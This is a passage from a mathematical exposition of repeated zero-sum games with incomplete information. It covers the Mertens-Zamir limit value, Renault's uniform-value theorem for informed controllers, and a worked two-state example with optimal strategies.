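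To see that Player 1 cannot guarantee more, suppose Player 1 uses a strategy σ. As in the game with one secret, the squared movements of Player 2's belief about k have a bounded expected sum. This sum may depend on how Player 2 plays, and Renault calls its largest possible value the informational content of σ. Player 2 starts with a strategy that doesn't use l and brings the expected sum over the first N stages close to this value, where N depends on σ but not on the length of the game. After stage N, nothing Player 2 does can make the belief move much, so Player 1 is playing almost as if k did not matter. Player 2 then splits q in the best way for the current belief p_N and plays optimally in the average matrix from then on. This holds Player 1 to about Vex_q u(p_N, q). The possible beliefs p_N average to p, so the long-run average payoff is at most Cav_p Vex_q u(p, q), up to a small error.

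The same proof, with the players exchanged, gives the minmax formula. Mertens and Zamir, in *Minmax and maxmin of repeated games with incomplete information*, later extended both formulas to a wider class of games.

### A game in which it pays to reveal second

Mertens and Zamir found a game in which the two guarantees differ, and Renault gives its matrices. Each secret is 1 or 2. Player 1 has two rows and Player 2 has four columns. The payoff is 0 except in these cases:

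| | C1 | C2 | C3 | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T**, if k = 1 and l = 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| **T**, if k = 2 and l = 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **B**, if k = 1 and l = 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| **B**, if k = 2 and l = 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that k = 1 and q the probability that l = 1. In the average matrix, T pays p − q or its negative, and B pays 1 − p − q or its negative. The four columns are the four combinations of signs, so Player 2 can make both rows cost Player 1 something, and Player 1 can only choose the cheaper row. Hence

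u(p, q) = −min(|p − q|, |1 − p − q|).

Chance draws each secret with equal odds, so p = q = 1/2. If neither player ever reveals anything, the payoff is u(1/2, 1/2) = 0, the maximum of u.

Suppose Player 1 commits to a strategy and Player 2 replies to it. If Player 1 reveals nothing, Player 2 reveals l completely, so q becomes 0 or 1, and u(1/2, 0) = u(1/2, 1) = −1/2. If Player 1 reveals k completely, Player 2 keeps l secret, and again u(0, 1/2) = u(1, 1/2) = −1/2. Player 1 does better by revealing k partially. At a belief p ≤ 1/2, Player 2 can either reveal nothing, which gives p − 1/2, or reveal everything, which gives −p. No other split is better for Player 2. Player 1 therefore gets −max(p, 1/2 − p), which is largest at p = 1/4, where it equals −1/4. By symmetry, p = 3/4 also gives −1/4. The maxmin is therefore −1/4, which Player 1 achieves by splitting 1/2 into 1/4 and 3/4.

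Now suppose that Player 2 must choose a strategy first. Wherever Player 2 moves q, Player 1 can move p from 1/2 to q or 1 − q with equal probability. Since u is 0 at both points, the minmax is 0.

The player who reveals second can choose what to reveal based on what the other has revealed, and in this game that advantage is worth 1/4. Player 1 cannot guarantee this advantage by staying silent until Player 2 has revealed something and then answering, because what Player 2's actions reveal depends on Player 2's strategy, which Player 1 does not know. The same sequence of columns may disclose l under one strategy and nothing under another.

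### The limit value

In *The value of two-person zero-sum repeated games with lack of information* (1971), Mertens and Zamir proved that v_n nevertheless converges. The discounted values converge to the same limit, which is the only continuous function v that satisfies both

v = Cav_p min(u, v) and v = Vex_q max(u, v).

In these games the asymptotic value always exists but the uniform value may not, as Gensbittel and Renault (2018), in *The value of Markov Chain Games with incomplete information on both sides*, and Laraki and Sorin state. Ziliotto also lists Mertens and Zamir's 1971 paper among the cases in which Mertens's conjecture that the limit value exists is true. Castellon Koltun and colleagues mistakenly write in the introduction to a recent paper that Mertens and Zamir proved that the asymptotic value need not exist.

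By the first equation, v(p, q) is the highest average of min(u, v) that Player 1 can reach by splitting p. Since v is concave in p, no split raises the average of v, so min(u, v) must equal v at every point p_s of the best split, which means u ≥ v there. If u(p, q) < v(p, q), Player 1 would do worse by staying silent and should reveal just enough to move p to points where u ≥ v. Player 1 loses nothing by doing this, because the average of v stays the same. By the second equation, Player 2 should reveal information wherever u > v, and can move q to points where u ≤ v without loss. Where u = v, neither player needs to reveal anything.

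One can solve the two equations for the game above. Replacing p by 1 − p or q by 1 − q does not change v, so it is enough to describe v for p and q up to 1/2. In the last row, r = (1 − √(1 − 2p))/2.

| Beliefs | v(p, q) | If u < v, Player 1 moves p to | If u > v, Player 2 moves q to |
|---|---|---|---|
| p ≥ 3/8 and q ≥ 1/4 | −1/8 | 3/8 or 5/8 | 1/4 or 3/4 |
| q ≤ 1/4 and p ≥ 2q(1 − q) | −q(1 − 2q) | 2q(1 − q) or 1 − 2q(1 − q) | does not occur |
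| all others | p + q − 1 + (1 − 2q)√(1 − 2p) | does not occur | r or 1/2 |

So the limit value at p = q = 1/2 is −1/8, halfway between the maxmin and the minmax. The table also shows who reveals what. At the start u = 0, which is more than −1/8, so Player 2 must reveal first, moving q to 1/4 or 3/4. If q moves to 1/4, then u(1/2, 1/4) = −1/4, which is less than −1/8, so Player 1 reveals next, moving p to 3/8 or 5/8. At both points u is exactly −1/8, and neither player reveals anything more.

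Player 2 could reveal more at this point, say by moving q from 1/4 to 0 or 1/2 with equal probability. If p = 3/8 and Player 1 did not react, this would lower the average payoff to −1/4. But Player 1 would respond at q = 0 by revealing k, which brings the payoff there back to 0. The limit values at the two new points are 0 and −1/8, which average to −1/16, so revealing more leaves Player 2 worse off.

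The long finite game gives Player 1 more than the maxmin because Player 1 can choose a strategy that depends on the game's length n. In the argument for the maxmin, Player 2 waits N stages until Player 1, playing σ, has nothing more to reveal. If σ is fixed and the game is long enough, this wait has a negligible effect on the average payoff. But when n is known, Player 1 can hold back information for, say, half the game, and waiting then hurts Player 2, who gets 0 per stage in the meantime.

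### Why the values converge

The proof that v_n converges to v starts from this reading of the equations. For fixed n, the minmax theorem implies that Player 1 only needs a good reply to each strategy τ of Player 2. Knowing τ, Player 1 can compute both beliefs, p_t and q_t, after every stage. In the reply that Gensbittel and Renault describe, Player 1 plays an optimal action of the average matrix if u(p_t, q_t) ≥ v(p_t, q_t), and otherwise first splits p_t to points where u ≥ v.

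If Player 2 ignored l at the next stage, the expected payoff would be at least v(p_t, q_t). Player 2's use of l can lower it by at most the expected movement of q_t, exactly as Player 1's use of k could raise the payoff in the game with one secret. The average movement over n stages is again of order 1/√n. It remains to check that v(p_t, q_t) does not drift downwards. Player 1's splits do not lower its average. Player 2's revelations cannot lower it either, since v is convex in q. With payoffs in [0, 1], this gives

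v_n(p, q) ≥ v(p, q) − (1/√n) Σ_l √(q^l(1 − q^l)),

and the same argument for Player 2 gives

v_n(p, q) ≤ v(p, q) + (1/√n) Σ_k √(p^k(1 − p^k)).

So v_n converges to any continuous solution of the two equations, and there is therefore at most one. In the example both sums equal 1, and the bounds also hold because no payoff exceeds 1 in absolute value. So v_n is within 1/√n of −1/8, and from 65 stages on it lies strictly between the maxmin and the minmax.

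Mertens and Zamir proved, as a separate theorem about functions, that a solution exists for every continuous u. Consider the continuous functions w that are convex in q and satisfy w ≤ Cav_p min(u, w). The reply above works for each of them, so Player 1 can secure every such w in long games. Player 2 can do the same with the functions that are concave in p and satisfy w ≥ Vex_q max(u, w). Mertens and Zamir showed that the supremum of the first family equals the infimum of the second, and that this common function solves both equations. Gensbittel and Renault point out that Mertens and Zamir already had examples in which v is not semi-algebraic, meaning that no finite set of polynomial equations and inequalities describes it. By contrast, the limit value of a finite game in which both players see the state is always semi-algebraic.

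A uniform value would exist if each player could see how the other moves the beliefs. Renault reports in the 2015 notes that Miquel Oliu-Barton proved this for the splitting game, in which the players move the beliefs p and q directly and each sees the other's moves.

The value can also depend on what the players know about the game's length. Neyman (2012), in *The Value of Two-Person Zero-Sum Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that every number between the maxmin and the minmax is the value of some long finite game in which the number of stages is uncertain and the players have different information about it. In the example, these numbers range from −1/4 to 0.

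The players' secrets can be correlated. Chance may draw one parameter r from a finite set and tell each player some feature of it, so each player's secret gives information about the other's. After Player 1's first action, Player 2's belief can then move only to distributions obtained by reweighting the original one according to what Player 1 knows. Renault explains that the formulas for the maxmin, the minmax and the limit value carry over if one defines concavity and convexity along such moves. *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* (2014) records that the limit also stays the same for other ways of weighting the stages, as long as the largest weight goes to 0. If the players receive signals instead of seeing the actions, the limit value still exists when the signals do not depend on the state. Renault listed the case of state-dependent signals as an open problem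 in 2015.

### Secrets that change

Gensbittel and Renault let both secrets change over time. Player 1 privately watches a Markov chain on K, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one, and Player 2 privately watches an independent Markov chain on L. Neither player's actions affect either chain. Both players see all actions, and each stage's payoff depends on the two current states and the two actions. They prove that v_n converges in every such game.

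A player's information about a changing state may go out of date. Suppose that Player 2's state stays at 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise moves to 2, and that from 2 it always returns to 1. In the long run it is at 1 four fifths of the time. If Player 1 finds out that the state is 2 now, the probability of state 1 is 1 at the next stage, then 3/4, then 13/16. After five stages it is within 0.001 of 4/5, so the information is almost useless by then.

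If both chains are like this, the game even has a uniform value. Player 1 can play in rounds, each of which starts with T_0 stages of ignoring the secret, until both beliefs are close to their long-run values p* and q*. For the rest of the round, Player 1 plays an optimal strategy of the T_1-stage game that starts from p* and q*, with T_1 much larger than T_0. This guarantees Player 1 about v_{T_1}(p*, q*) per stage, and Player 2 can hold Player 1 to about that amount in the same way. Neither player gains by waiting for the other's private information to run out, because the chains keep producing more.

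In other chains, some information expires and some does not. One of Gensbittel and Renault's examples is a chain with three states, a, b and c. From a or b, the chain stays put with probability 2/3 and moves to the other with probability 1/3, while from c it never moves. If Player 2 learns that the state is a, the probability of a is 2/3 at the next stage, then 5/9, then 14/27, and it tends to 1/2. But if Player 2 learns that the state is not c, this stays true forever. The sets {a, b} and {c} are the chain's recurrence classes, which means that once the chain is in one of them, it never leaves and keeps returning to every state in it. The chain's class is long-term information, and its position within the class is short-term information.

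A player can use short-term information without revealing any long-term information. Gensbittel and Renault call a strategy non-revealing if it never changes the opponent's belief about the recurrence class. Suppose a and b are equally likely, and Player 1 plays T in state a, plays B in state b, and tosses a coin between them in state c. Player 2 then learns something about whether the state is a or b, but each action has probability 1/2 in both classes, {a, b} and {c}, so the probability of c does not change. With fixed secrets, every state is its own class, so a non-revealing strategy must ignore the state, as before.

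One matrix no longer determines the non-revealing value, because an action that tells the opponent something about a and b still matters for a few stages. The authors therefore study the non-revealing game over n stages, show that its value converges, and put the limit in place of u in the two equations of Mertens and Zamir. The solution is the limit value of the original game. (They first remove two complications. Both players can wait until the chains have left for good any states to which they will not return. And a chain that alternates between two states becomes a fixed secret once one groups the stages in pairs.)

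The proof follows the one for fixed secrets, but treats long blocks of stages as single stages. After each block, Player 1 computes the beliefs, splits if the non-revealing value is too low, and plays an optimal non-revealing strategy for the next block. Beliefs about the current state no longer form a martingale, because the chain changes them even when nobody reveals anything, but beliefs about the recurrence class still do, so a player can reveal only a limited amount of long-term information, however long the game. The hardest step is to bound how sensitive the non-revealing values are to the beliefs as n grows. Gensbittel and Renault prove that, with payoffs between −1 and 1, these values change by at most three times the change in the beliefs, for every n. They prove only that the limit value exists, because their model includes fixed secrets as a special case, and the uniform value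 may fail to exist whenever both players have long-term information.

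## When is a player fully informed and in control, and what is then guaranteed?

When both players have lasting private information, a uniform value may fail to exist because neither player can see how the other's actions change the beliefs. If only Player 1 has private information, Player 1 may be able to work out exactly what Player 2 believes at every stage. In *The value of Repeated Games with an informed controller*, Renault (2011) states what Player 1 must know to do this and what Player 2 must be unable to influence. He proves that every game meeting these conditions has a uniform value, even if the state changes over time and Player 1's actions affect it.

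### The two assumptions

In the general model, chance draws the next state k′, Player 1's signal a and Player 2's signal b jointly from a distribution Q(k, i, j), which may depend on the current state k and both players' actions i and j. Renault makes two assumptions.

- HA′: Player 1 is informed, meaning that Player 1 can always deduce the state and Player 2's signal from Player 1's own signal. Formally, there are a function from A to K and a function from A to B such that, with probability 1 under π and under every Q(k, i, j), they turn Player 1's signal into the true state and Player 2's true signal.
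- HB′: Player 1 controls the transition, meaning that the joint law of the next state and Player 2's signal does not depend on Player 2's action. Formally, if one adds up Q(k, i, j) over Player 1's signals, the resulting distribution on K × B is the same for every j. Call it Q̄(k, i).

Suppose that the state is high or low, and that after each stage Player 2 receives a report on the new state that is correct with probability 3/4. HA′ holds if Player 1 sees both the state and the report. HB′ holds if Player 2's actions affect neither the state nor the accuracy of the report. If one of Player 2's actions makes the report more accurate, HB′ fails, even though Player 2 still cannot affect the state. Player 1 must control both the state and what Player 2 learns, but only in the sense that Player 2 cannot influence either, so HB′ also holds if the state changes by chance alone.

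Renault compares these assumptions with two simpler and stronger ones. Under HA, Player 1 can also deduce Player 2's last action. Under HB, the whole distribution Q(k, i, j), including the law of Player 1's signal, is the same for every j. HA and HB contradict each other whenever Player 2 has at least two actions, say L and R. HA implies that no signal Player 1 can receive after L can also arrive after R, so Q(k, i, L) and Q(k, i, R) must differ, whereas HB requires them to be equal. HA′ and HB′ avoid the contradiction because they allow Player 2's action to affect only what Player 1 learns about that action.

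Player 1 can do without this knowledge. Suppose that Player 2 holds the belief p, and that Player 1 plays action i with probability x^k(i) in state k. After the signal b, Bayes' rule gives each new state k′ a probability proportional to

Σ_{k,i} p^k x^k(i) Q̄(k, i)(k′, b).

Player 2's action does not appear in this expression, so Player 1, who knows p, x and b, can compute the new belief without having seen that action. Sorin's *Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* makes the same observation about a broader class of games, in which Player 1 needs to be able to compute Player 2's beliefs but does not otherwise need to know Player 2's moves. In the Big Match, by contrast, Player 1 can guarantee nothing without seeing Player 2's actions, because Player 2's choice decides whether the match ends at 1 or at 0. HB′ does not allow Player 2 this influence.

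Whether HB′ holds can depend on how Player 2's signal is written. In Aumann and Maschler's game, both players see both actions after each stage. If Player 2's signal is written as the pair (i, j), its law depends on j and HB′ fails. But Player 2 remembers j, so writing the signal as i alone does not change the game, and HB′ then holds.

### The theorem

Under HA′ and HB′, Renault proves that the game has a uniform value v*, for every initial distribution that satisfies HA′, and that

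v* = inf_{n≥1} sup_{m≥0} v_{m,n} = sup_{m≥0} inf_{n≥1} v_{m,n}.

Here v_{m,n} is the value of a game of m + n stages in which only the payoffs from the last n count. Both players know m and n from the start. Player 1 can use the first m stages to move the state, and Player 2's belief about it, to a favourable position.

In the first formula, the adversary picks the number n of stages that count toward the payoff, and Player 1 then chooses the best preparation time m for that n. In the second, Player 1 chooses m first, and the adversary then picks the n that is worst for Player 1. Player 1 does at least as well by choosing m after learning n, so the second expression never exceeds the first. By the theorem, the two are equal in these games.

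A small example shows why the formulas include preparation time. Suppose the state starts "outside", where every payoff is 0, and Player 1 can move "inside", where every payoff is 1 forever. The uniform value is 1. But v_{0,1} = 0, because Player 1 earns nothing in the first stage, so the infimum of the ordinary values v_n is 0. With one stage of preparation, v_{1,n} = 1 for every n, and both formulas give 1.

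The two formulas can differ in a game with infinitely many states, even with only one player. Suppose the player can save for any number s of stages, earning nothing, then receive 1 per stage for the next s stages and nothing after that. This game needs infinitely many states because the state has to record the savings, which can grow without limit.

- If n comes first, the player chooses m = n, saves during the unpaid stages and draws 1 at every paid stage. So inf_n sup_m v_{m,n} = 1.
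- If m comes first, a very long n makes the unpaid stages unimportant. The player has to save for about half of the time, and sup_m inf_n v_{m,n} = 1/2.
- The ordinary values v_n also converge to 1/2. But a player who does not know the length can guarantee only 0, because the savings run out at some stage, or the player never draws on them, and the average then tends to 0.

In Renault's games K is finite, but Player 2 can hold infinitely many beliefs, so ruling out something like this requires a proof. Renault does so by showing that the relevant values change little between nearby beliefs.

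The first formula also describes what Player 2 can guarantee. Player 2 picks n, divides the game into blocks of n stages and, in each block, plays optimally for the game in which only that block counts. Player 2's earlier actions do not make this harder, since under HB′ they affect neither the state nor what Player 2 learns. Player 1's expected average payoff is therefore at most v_{m,n} in the block that starts after m stages, and at most sup_m v_{m,n} over the whole game in the long run. With a suitable n, this bound is as close as one likes to inf_n sup_m v_{m,n}. It is harder to prove that Player 1 can guarantee the same amount.

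Besides the existence of v*, Renault proves that the n-stage values converge to it uniformly, meaning that for each ε a single n_0 works for all the initial distributions that HA′ allows. (This sense of "uniform" differs from the one in "uniform value".) For each ε, Player 1 has a strategy that secures v* − ε and chooses each mixed action based only on the stage number, the current state and Player 2's current belief. Player 2 has an optimal strategy, meaning a single strategy that, for every ε, concedes at most v* + ε in all long enough games. Renault left open whether Player 1 always has an optimal strategy too.

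### Fixed secrets and visible movement

Aumann and Maschler's game is the case in which the state never changes and Player 2's signal is Player 1's action. The preparation time then doesn't help Player 1. Player 1 can reveal nothing for m stages, so v_{m,n}(p) ≥ v_n(p). Revealing something during those stages would split Player 2's belief into beliefs that average to p, and this cannot raise the expected value of v_n because v_n is concave. So v_{m,n} = v_n, and both formulas reduce to inf_n v_n(p), which is Cav u(p).

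Dinah Rosenberg, Eilon Solan and Nicolas Vieille studied a model in which chance picks one of several stochastic games at the start, and only Player 1 learns which. Both players see the position as it changes, but only Player 1 knows the payoff table. In Renault's terms, the state is the pair (k, ξ), where k is the secret table and ξ is the visible position, and Player 2's signal consists of the new position and Player 1's action. If only Player 1's actions affect the position, HA′ and HB′ both hold.

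*Stochastic Games with a Single Controller and Incomplete Information* (Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, 2004) proves that this game has a value when the informed player controls the transitions. Renault notes that the informed player then also has an optimal strategy. The 2004 paper also proves that if the uninformed player controls the transitions instead, the maxmin and the minmax still exist but may differ.

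Sorin points out that if the probabilities of the next position depend on the secret k, Player 2 may learn about k from the position even when Player 1 ignores k. HA′ and HB′ allow for this, because Player 1 sees everything that Player 2 learns from the position.

### A hidden state that moves by itself

In the games of Rosenberg and colleagues, the secret part of the state never changes. Renault (2006), in *The value of Markov chain games with lack of information on one side*, studies games in which the secret changes but neither player controls it. Chance draws the first state from p, and each later state from a Markov chain with transition matrix M, where M_{kk′} is the probability of moving from k to k′. Player 1 learns the state before each stage, and both players see the actions. Neither model is a special case of the other. Renault proves that every Markov chain game of this kind has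 a uniform value and that Player 2 has an optimal strategy.

In the easiest chain, each new state is equally likely to be either of two states, whatever came before. Player 1's actions then reveal nothing about future states, so Player 1 can play each stage as if it were the last. In the hiding game, Player 1 can play T in state 1 and B in state 2 at every stage for an expected payoff of 1/2, compared with a uniform value of 1/4 when the state is fixed.

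In general, Renault has to isolate the long-term part of what Player 2 learns. Some chains move in cycles, and he therefore fixes a number L that is a multiple of the length of every cycle. After each stage n, Player 2 can forecast the state at a very distant stage tL + 1, assuming that Player 1 reveals nothing more. If p_n is Player 2's belief about the next state, this forecast is

q_n = lim_t p_n M^(tL−n).

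In the earlier chain, where a and b swap with probability 1/3 and c never moves, the beliefs (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) on a, b and c both lead to the forecast (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If Player 2 already knows that the state is not c, learning whether it is a or b changes the belief but leaves the forecast at (1/2, 1/2, 0).

The proof then has the same three parts as Aumann and Maschler's, with the forecast in place of the belief.

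First, Player 2 can again guarantee the limit of the n-stage values by playing in long, separate blocks. At the start of each block, the law of the state is close to the initial forecast q_0, and Player 2 plays optimally for that law.

Second, Renault restricts Player 1 to non-revealing strategies, here those that never change the forecast, and proves that the restricted game has a uniform value w(p). Player 1 can therefore guarantee w(p) in the original game. Player 1 can also guarantee Cav w(q_0) by waiting until the law of the state is close to q_0 and then splitting.

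Third, Renault shows that Player 1 cannot do better. The forecast is a belief about one distant state, so it is a martingale and changes little on average over a long game. He divides the game into T blocks of N stages, with N fixed and T large. In most blocks, Player 1's strategy is close to a non-revealing one, and Player 2 plays a best reply to that nearby strategy. This bounds the limit of v_n above by the concavification of the N-stage non-revealing value at q_0, for every N that is a multiple of L. As N grows, the bound falls to Cav w(q_0), which is therefore the uniform value.

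If the state is fixed, then L = 1, the forecast is the belief, w equals u, and the formula becomes Cav u(p). If instead the chain's distribution converges to the same limit from every starting state, the forecast never changes, whatever Player 1 does, and the uniform value is the same for every p. The formula usually gives no way to compute the value, because w is itself the value of an infinite game. The third step also uses a compactness argument, which shows that a nearby non-revealing strategy exists but gives no bound on how near it is. Renault therefore obtains no useful bound on the speed of convergence, unlike in Aumann and Maschler's case.

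The value stays the same if Player 1 cannot see Player 2's actions, or if Player 1 learns the whole sequence of states before the first stage. Each stage's payoff depends only on the current state and actions, so acting early on a future state cannot raise the current payoff and can only reveal that state to Player 2.

Renault ended the 2006 paper by asking whether the value still exists when Player 1's actions affect the chain, and when Player 2 receives a signal instead of seeing Player 1's action. The 2011 theorem shows that it does in both cases, as long as Player 1 can deduce the signal. The theorem also includes the result of Rosenberg and colleagues for an informed controller.

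### Games outside the theorem

Ordinary stochastic games, such as the Big Match, in which both players see the state and can influence it, satisfy HA′ but not HB′. They have a uniform value by Mertens and Neyman's theorem, so HB′ is not necessary for a uniform value to exist. The only games covered by both Renault's theorem and theirs are those in which both players see the state and only Player 1 controls it.

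Games in which Player 1 does not know exactly what Player 2 has learned also fall outside the theorem. Some of them still have a uniform value, including Aumann and Maschler's games with signals that Player 1 does not see. *Existence of the uniform value in repeated games with a more informed controller* (Gensbittel, Oliu-Barton and Venel, 2013) later weakened HA′ to cover some players who do not know the state itself. But one cannot simply drop HA′ or HB′. Renault cites a game by Sorin that satisfies HA′ but has no uniform value, and a game by Sorin and Zamir that satisfies HB′ but has no uniform value.

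## What does optimal play look like in a small example?

Renault's theorem proves that a uniform value exists, but finding the value and optimal strategies of a particular game is usually hard. In the accepted version of the 2011 paper, Renault works through a two-state game where both can be found with elementary arithmetic.

The payoffs are those of the hiding game: 1 for (T, L) in state k1 and for (B, R) in state k2, and 0 otherwise. With a fixed state and equal odds the value was 1/4. Here the state can change, in a way that depends on Player 1's action:

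| Current state | Next state after T | Next state after B |
|---|---|---|
| **k1** | k1 | k1 or k2, with equal odds |
| **k2** | k1 or k2, with equal odds | k1 or k2, with equal odds |

Each state is equally likely at the start. Before each stage, Player 1 learns the current state, and Player 2 learns only Player 1's previous action. Player 1 never sees Player 2's actions, and neither player sees the payoffs. Player 1 knows the state and everything Player 2 has learned, and Player 2's actions affect neither the state nor what Player 2 learns, so HA′ and HB′ both hold.

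### Payoffs and beliefs

Suppose for now that Player 2 knows Player 1's strategy, so that both players can compute Player 2's belief. Let p1 and p2 be the probabilities that this belief gives to k1 and k2, and let a1 and a2 be the probabilities with which Player 1 plays T in each state. If Player 2 plays L, Player 1 expects p1a1, and if Player 2 plays R, Player 1 expects p2(1 − a2). Since Player 2's action has no effect on later stages, Player 2 can simply choose the cheaper column. The payoff of the stage is then

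min(p1a1, p2(1 − a2)).

If Player 1 plays B, chance redraws the state evenly, so Player 2's belief in k1 goes back to 1/2 whatever it was before. Player 1 plays T with probability p1a1 + p2a2, and after a T the probability of k1 becomes

(p1a1 + p2a2/2) / (p1a1 + p2a2).

In the numerator, p1a1 covers the case where the state was k1 and stayed there, and p2a2/2 covers the case where the state was k2 and moved to k1 by chance. The fraction is never below 1/2, so Player 2 always considers k1 at least as likely as k2.

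### Player 1's strategy

Player 1's optimal strategy is to play B in k2, and to play T in k1 with probability p2/p1. Both terms of the minimum then equal p2, so Player 2 does equally well with either column.

At the first stage p1 = p2 = 1/2, so Player 1 plays T in k1 and B in k2 with probability 1. The expected payoff is 1/2, and the action reveals the state to Player 2. If Player 1 played B, this does no harm, because the state has been redrawn at random and Player 2's belief is back at 1/2. If Player 1 played T, the state is still k1 and Player 2 knows it. Now p2/p1 = 0, so Player 1 plays B, earns 0, and brings the belief back to 1/2.

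Only two beliefs ever occur. From 1/2, the belief moves to 1 with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays, and from 1 it always returns to 1/2. If w is the long-run share of stages at belief 1/2, then the share at belief 1 is w/2, and since the two add up to 1, w = 2/3. The long-run average payoff is

(2/3)(1/2) + (1/3)(0) = 1/3.

Player 1 can follow this strategy without calculating any beliefs, by playing T if the state is k1 and the previous action was not T, and B otherwise.

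Two simpler strategies do worse. Suppose Player 1 always plays T in k1 and B in k2. Player 2 learns from the first T that the state is k1, and the state stays there as long as Player 1 keeps playing T. Player 2 then plays R at every later stage, so the payoff is 0 from then on. The first T comes at the second stage on average, so Player 1 expects a total of one point, however long the game lasts. The second strategy is to ignore the state and play T with the same probability in both. Then a1 = a2, and the payoff of a stage is at most p1p2, which is never more than 1/4.

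### The price of a revealing action

To show that no strategy of Player 1 earns more than 1/3 against a Player 2 who knows it, one can use an equation from the theory of decision problems with a single player. Hörner, Rosenberg and colleagues (2006), in *On a Markov Game with Incomplete Information*, apply it to a related game. One looks for a number v and a bounded function V of the belief such that, at every belief p,

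v + V(p) = max over (a1, a2) of [payoff of the stage + expected V at the next belief].

If such a pair exists, v is the best long-run average, and any strategy that attains the maximum at every belief is optimal. Bressaud and Quas (2014), in *Dynamical Analysis of a Repeated Game with Incomplete Information*, interpret V as the relative score of a position, or how much more or less Player 1 collects in total by starting there rather than elsewhere.

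In Renault's example, v = 1/3 and V(p) = (1 − 2p1)/3 solve the equation. This V is 0 at belief 1/2 and −1/3 at belief 1. After B the next score is 0. The probability of T times the score after T comes to

(p1a1 + p2a2 − 2p1a1 − p2a2)/3 = −p1a1/3.

The quantity to maximise is therefore

min(p1a1, p2(1 − a2)) − p1a1/3.

Raising a2 can only lower the first term and has no effect on the second, so Player 1 should set a2 = 0. As a1 rises, the first term grows at the same rate as p1a1 until p1a1 reaches p2, then stays constant, while the second term keeps falling. The maximum is 2p2/3, reached at p1a1 = p2, which is the strategy above. The left side of the equation, 1/3 + (1 − 2p1)/3, also equals 2p2/3.

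The term −p1a1/3 is the loss from revealing k1. Each time Player 1 plays T in k1, the state does not change, and Player 2 can use what the action revealed. Player 1 then has to play B for one stage, with payoff 0, to make that information worthless. This loses the average payoff of a stage, which is 1/3. T in k1 is still worth playing as long as each unit of probability adds a full point to the minimum. Once p1a1 exceeds p2, raising it further adds nothing to the minimum and only increases the loss.

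The equation also covers games of finite length. Summing it over n stages cancels all the scores except the first, which is 0, and the last, which lies between −1/3 and 0. So Player 1's strategy earns at least n/3 in total for every n. It earns this against every strategy of Player 2 because it makes both columns equally bad for Player 2 at every stage.

### Player 2's strategy

Because Player 1's optimal strategy always leaves Player 2 indifferent, every strategy of Player 2 is a best reply to it. Some of these strategies are still unsafe, because Player 1 can exploit them by changing strategy.

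If Player 2 always plays R, Player 1 can always play B. Chance then redraws the state at every stage, the state is k2 half of the time, and Player 1 earns 1/2 per stage.

A more natural strategy for Player 2 is to bet on k1 when it is the likelier state, by playing R, and to play L when the belief is exactly 1/2. Player 1 can respond by playing T in both states when the belief is 1/2. This earns 1 if the state is k1, so 1/2 on average, and moves the belief to 3/4. At the next stage Player 2 plays R and Player 1 plays B in both states, which earns 1 if the state is k2, so 1/4 on average. The belief then returns to 1/2 and the cycle repeats, so Player 1 gets an average of 3/4 every two stages, or 3/8 per stage.

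Player 2 does better by mixing at belief 1/2. In Renault's optimal strategy, Player 2 plays R if Player 1's last action was T. At the first stage, or if Player 1's last action was B, Player 2 plays L with probability 2/3 and R with probability 1/3.

Against this strategy, Player 1 faces a decision problem with four positions, each consisting of the current state and Player 1's last action. The same equation applies, with one score for each position. In the table, the value of an action is the expected stage payoff plus the expected score of the next position.

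| Position | Score | Value of T | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **k1 after T** | −1/3 | 0 − 1/3 = −1/3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| **k2 after T** | 2/3 | 0 + 1/6 = 1/6 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| **k1 after B** | 0 | 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| **k2 after B** | 0 | 0 + 1/6 = 1/6 | 1/3 + 0 = 1/3 |

For example, in k1 after B, Player 2 plays L with probability 2/3, so playing T earns 2/3 now and leads to k1 after T, whose score is −1/3. In k2 after B, playing T earns nothing now and leads to one of the first two positions with equal probability. Their average score is (−1/3 + 2/3)/2 = 1/6.

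In every row, the larger of the two values is 1/3 more than the score, so the equation holds with v = 1/3. Player 1's best reply is to play T in k1 after B, and B everywhere else, which is the strategy Player 1 was already using. No strategy of Player 1 earns a long-run average above 1/3.

The last row shows why the mixture works. Playing T in k2 is a bluff that gives up the current stage's payoff to make Player 2 play R at the next stage, when the state may again be k2. Under the rule where Player 2 always plays L at belief 1/2, the bluff loses nothing, because B in k2 earns nothing against L. If Player 2 sometimes plays R after a B, then B in k2 has a positive expected payoff, and with Renault's odds it is worth more than the bluff.

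The odds do not have to be exactly 2/3. Suppose Player 2 always plays R after T and plays L with probability b after B. If one solves the same four-position problem for every b, the most Player 1 can get per stage is

- (1 − b)/2 if b is at most 1/3, by always playing B;
- 1/3 if b lies between 1/3 and 5/6, by playing the optimal strategy;
- (1 + 2b)/8 if b is at least 5/6, by playing T whenever the last action was B, and B otherwise.

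Setting b = 0 and b = 1 gives the two bad strategies of Player 2, with losses of 1/2 and 3/8. Even tossing a fair coin after B is optimal for Player 2. In the middle range, a higher b raises Player 1's payoff for T in k1 and lowers it by the same amount for B in k2. The two states are equally likely after a B, so Player 1's expected payoff stays the same.

Adding up the equation over n stages gives a bound for finite games here too. The first position has score 0 and no position has a score below −1/3, so Player 2 concedes at most n/3 + 1/3 in total. Player 1 secures at least n/3, so

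1/3 ≤ v_n ≤ 1/3 + 1/(3n).

The uniform value is therefore 1/3, and the two strategies achieve it exactly, with no ε error. Renault asks whether it matters that the players know the number of stages. It hardly matters in this game, because knowing the number gains either player at most 1/3 of a point in total over the whole game.

### Why Player 2 can follow the belief here

Player 2's strategy was derived from beliefs, which depend on Player 1's strategy, but it uses only Player 1's last action. This works because of the special transitions. After B, the probability of k1 is exactly 1/2, whatever Player 1's strategy. After T, the probability depends on a1 and a2. It is 1 if Player 1 plays T only in k1, and 3/4 if the belief was 1/2 and Player 1 plays T in both states. It is above 1/2 unless Player 1 never plays T in k1, and Player 2 replies R whenever it is above 1/2. Player 2's strategy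 still works if Player 1 plays T only in k2, because the table covers every possible behaviour of Player 1.

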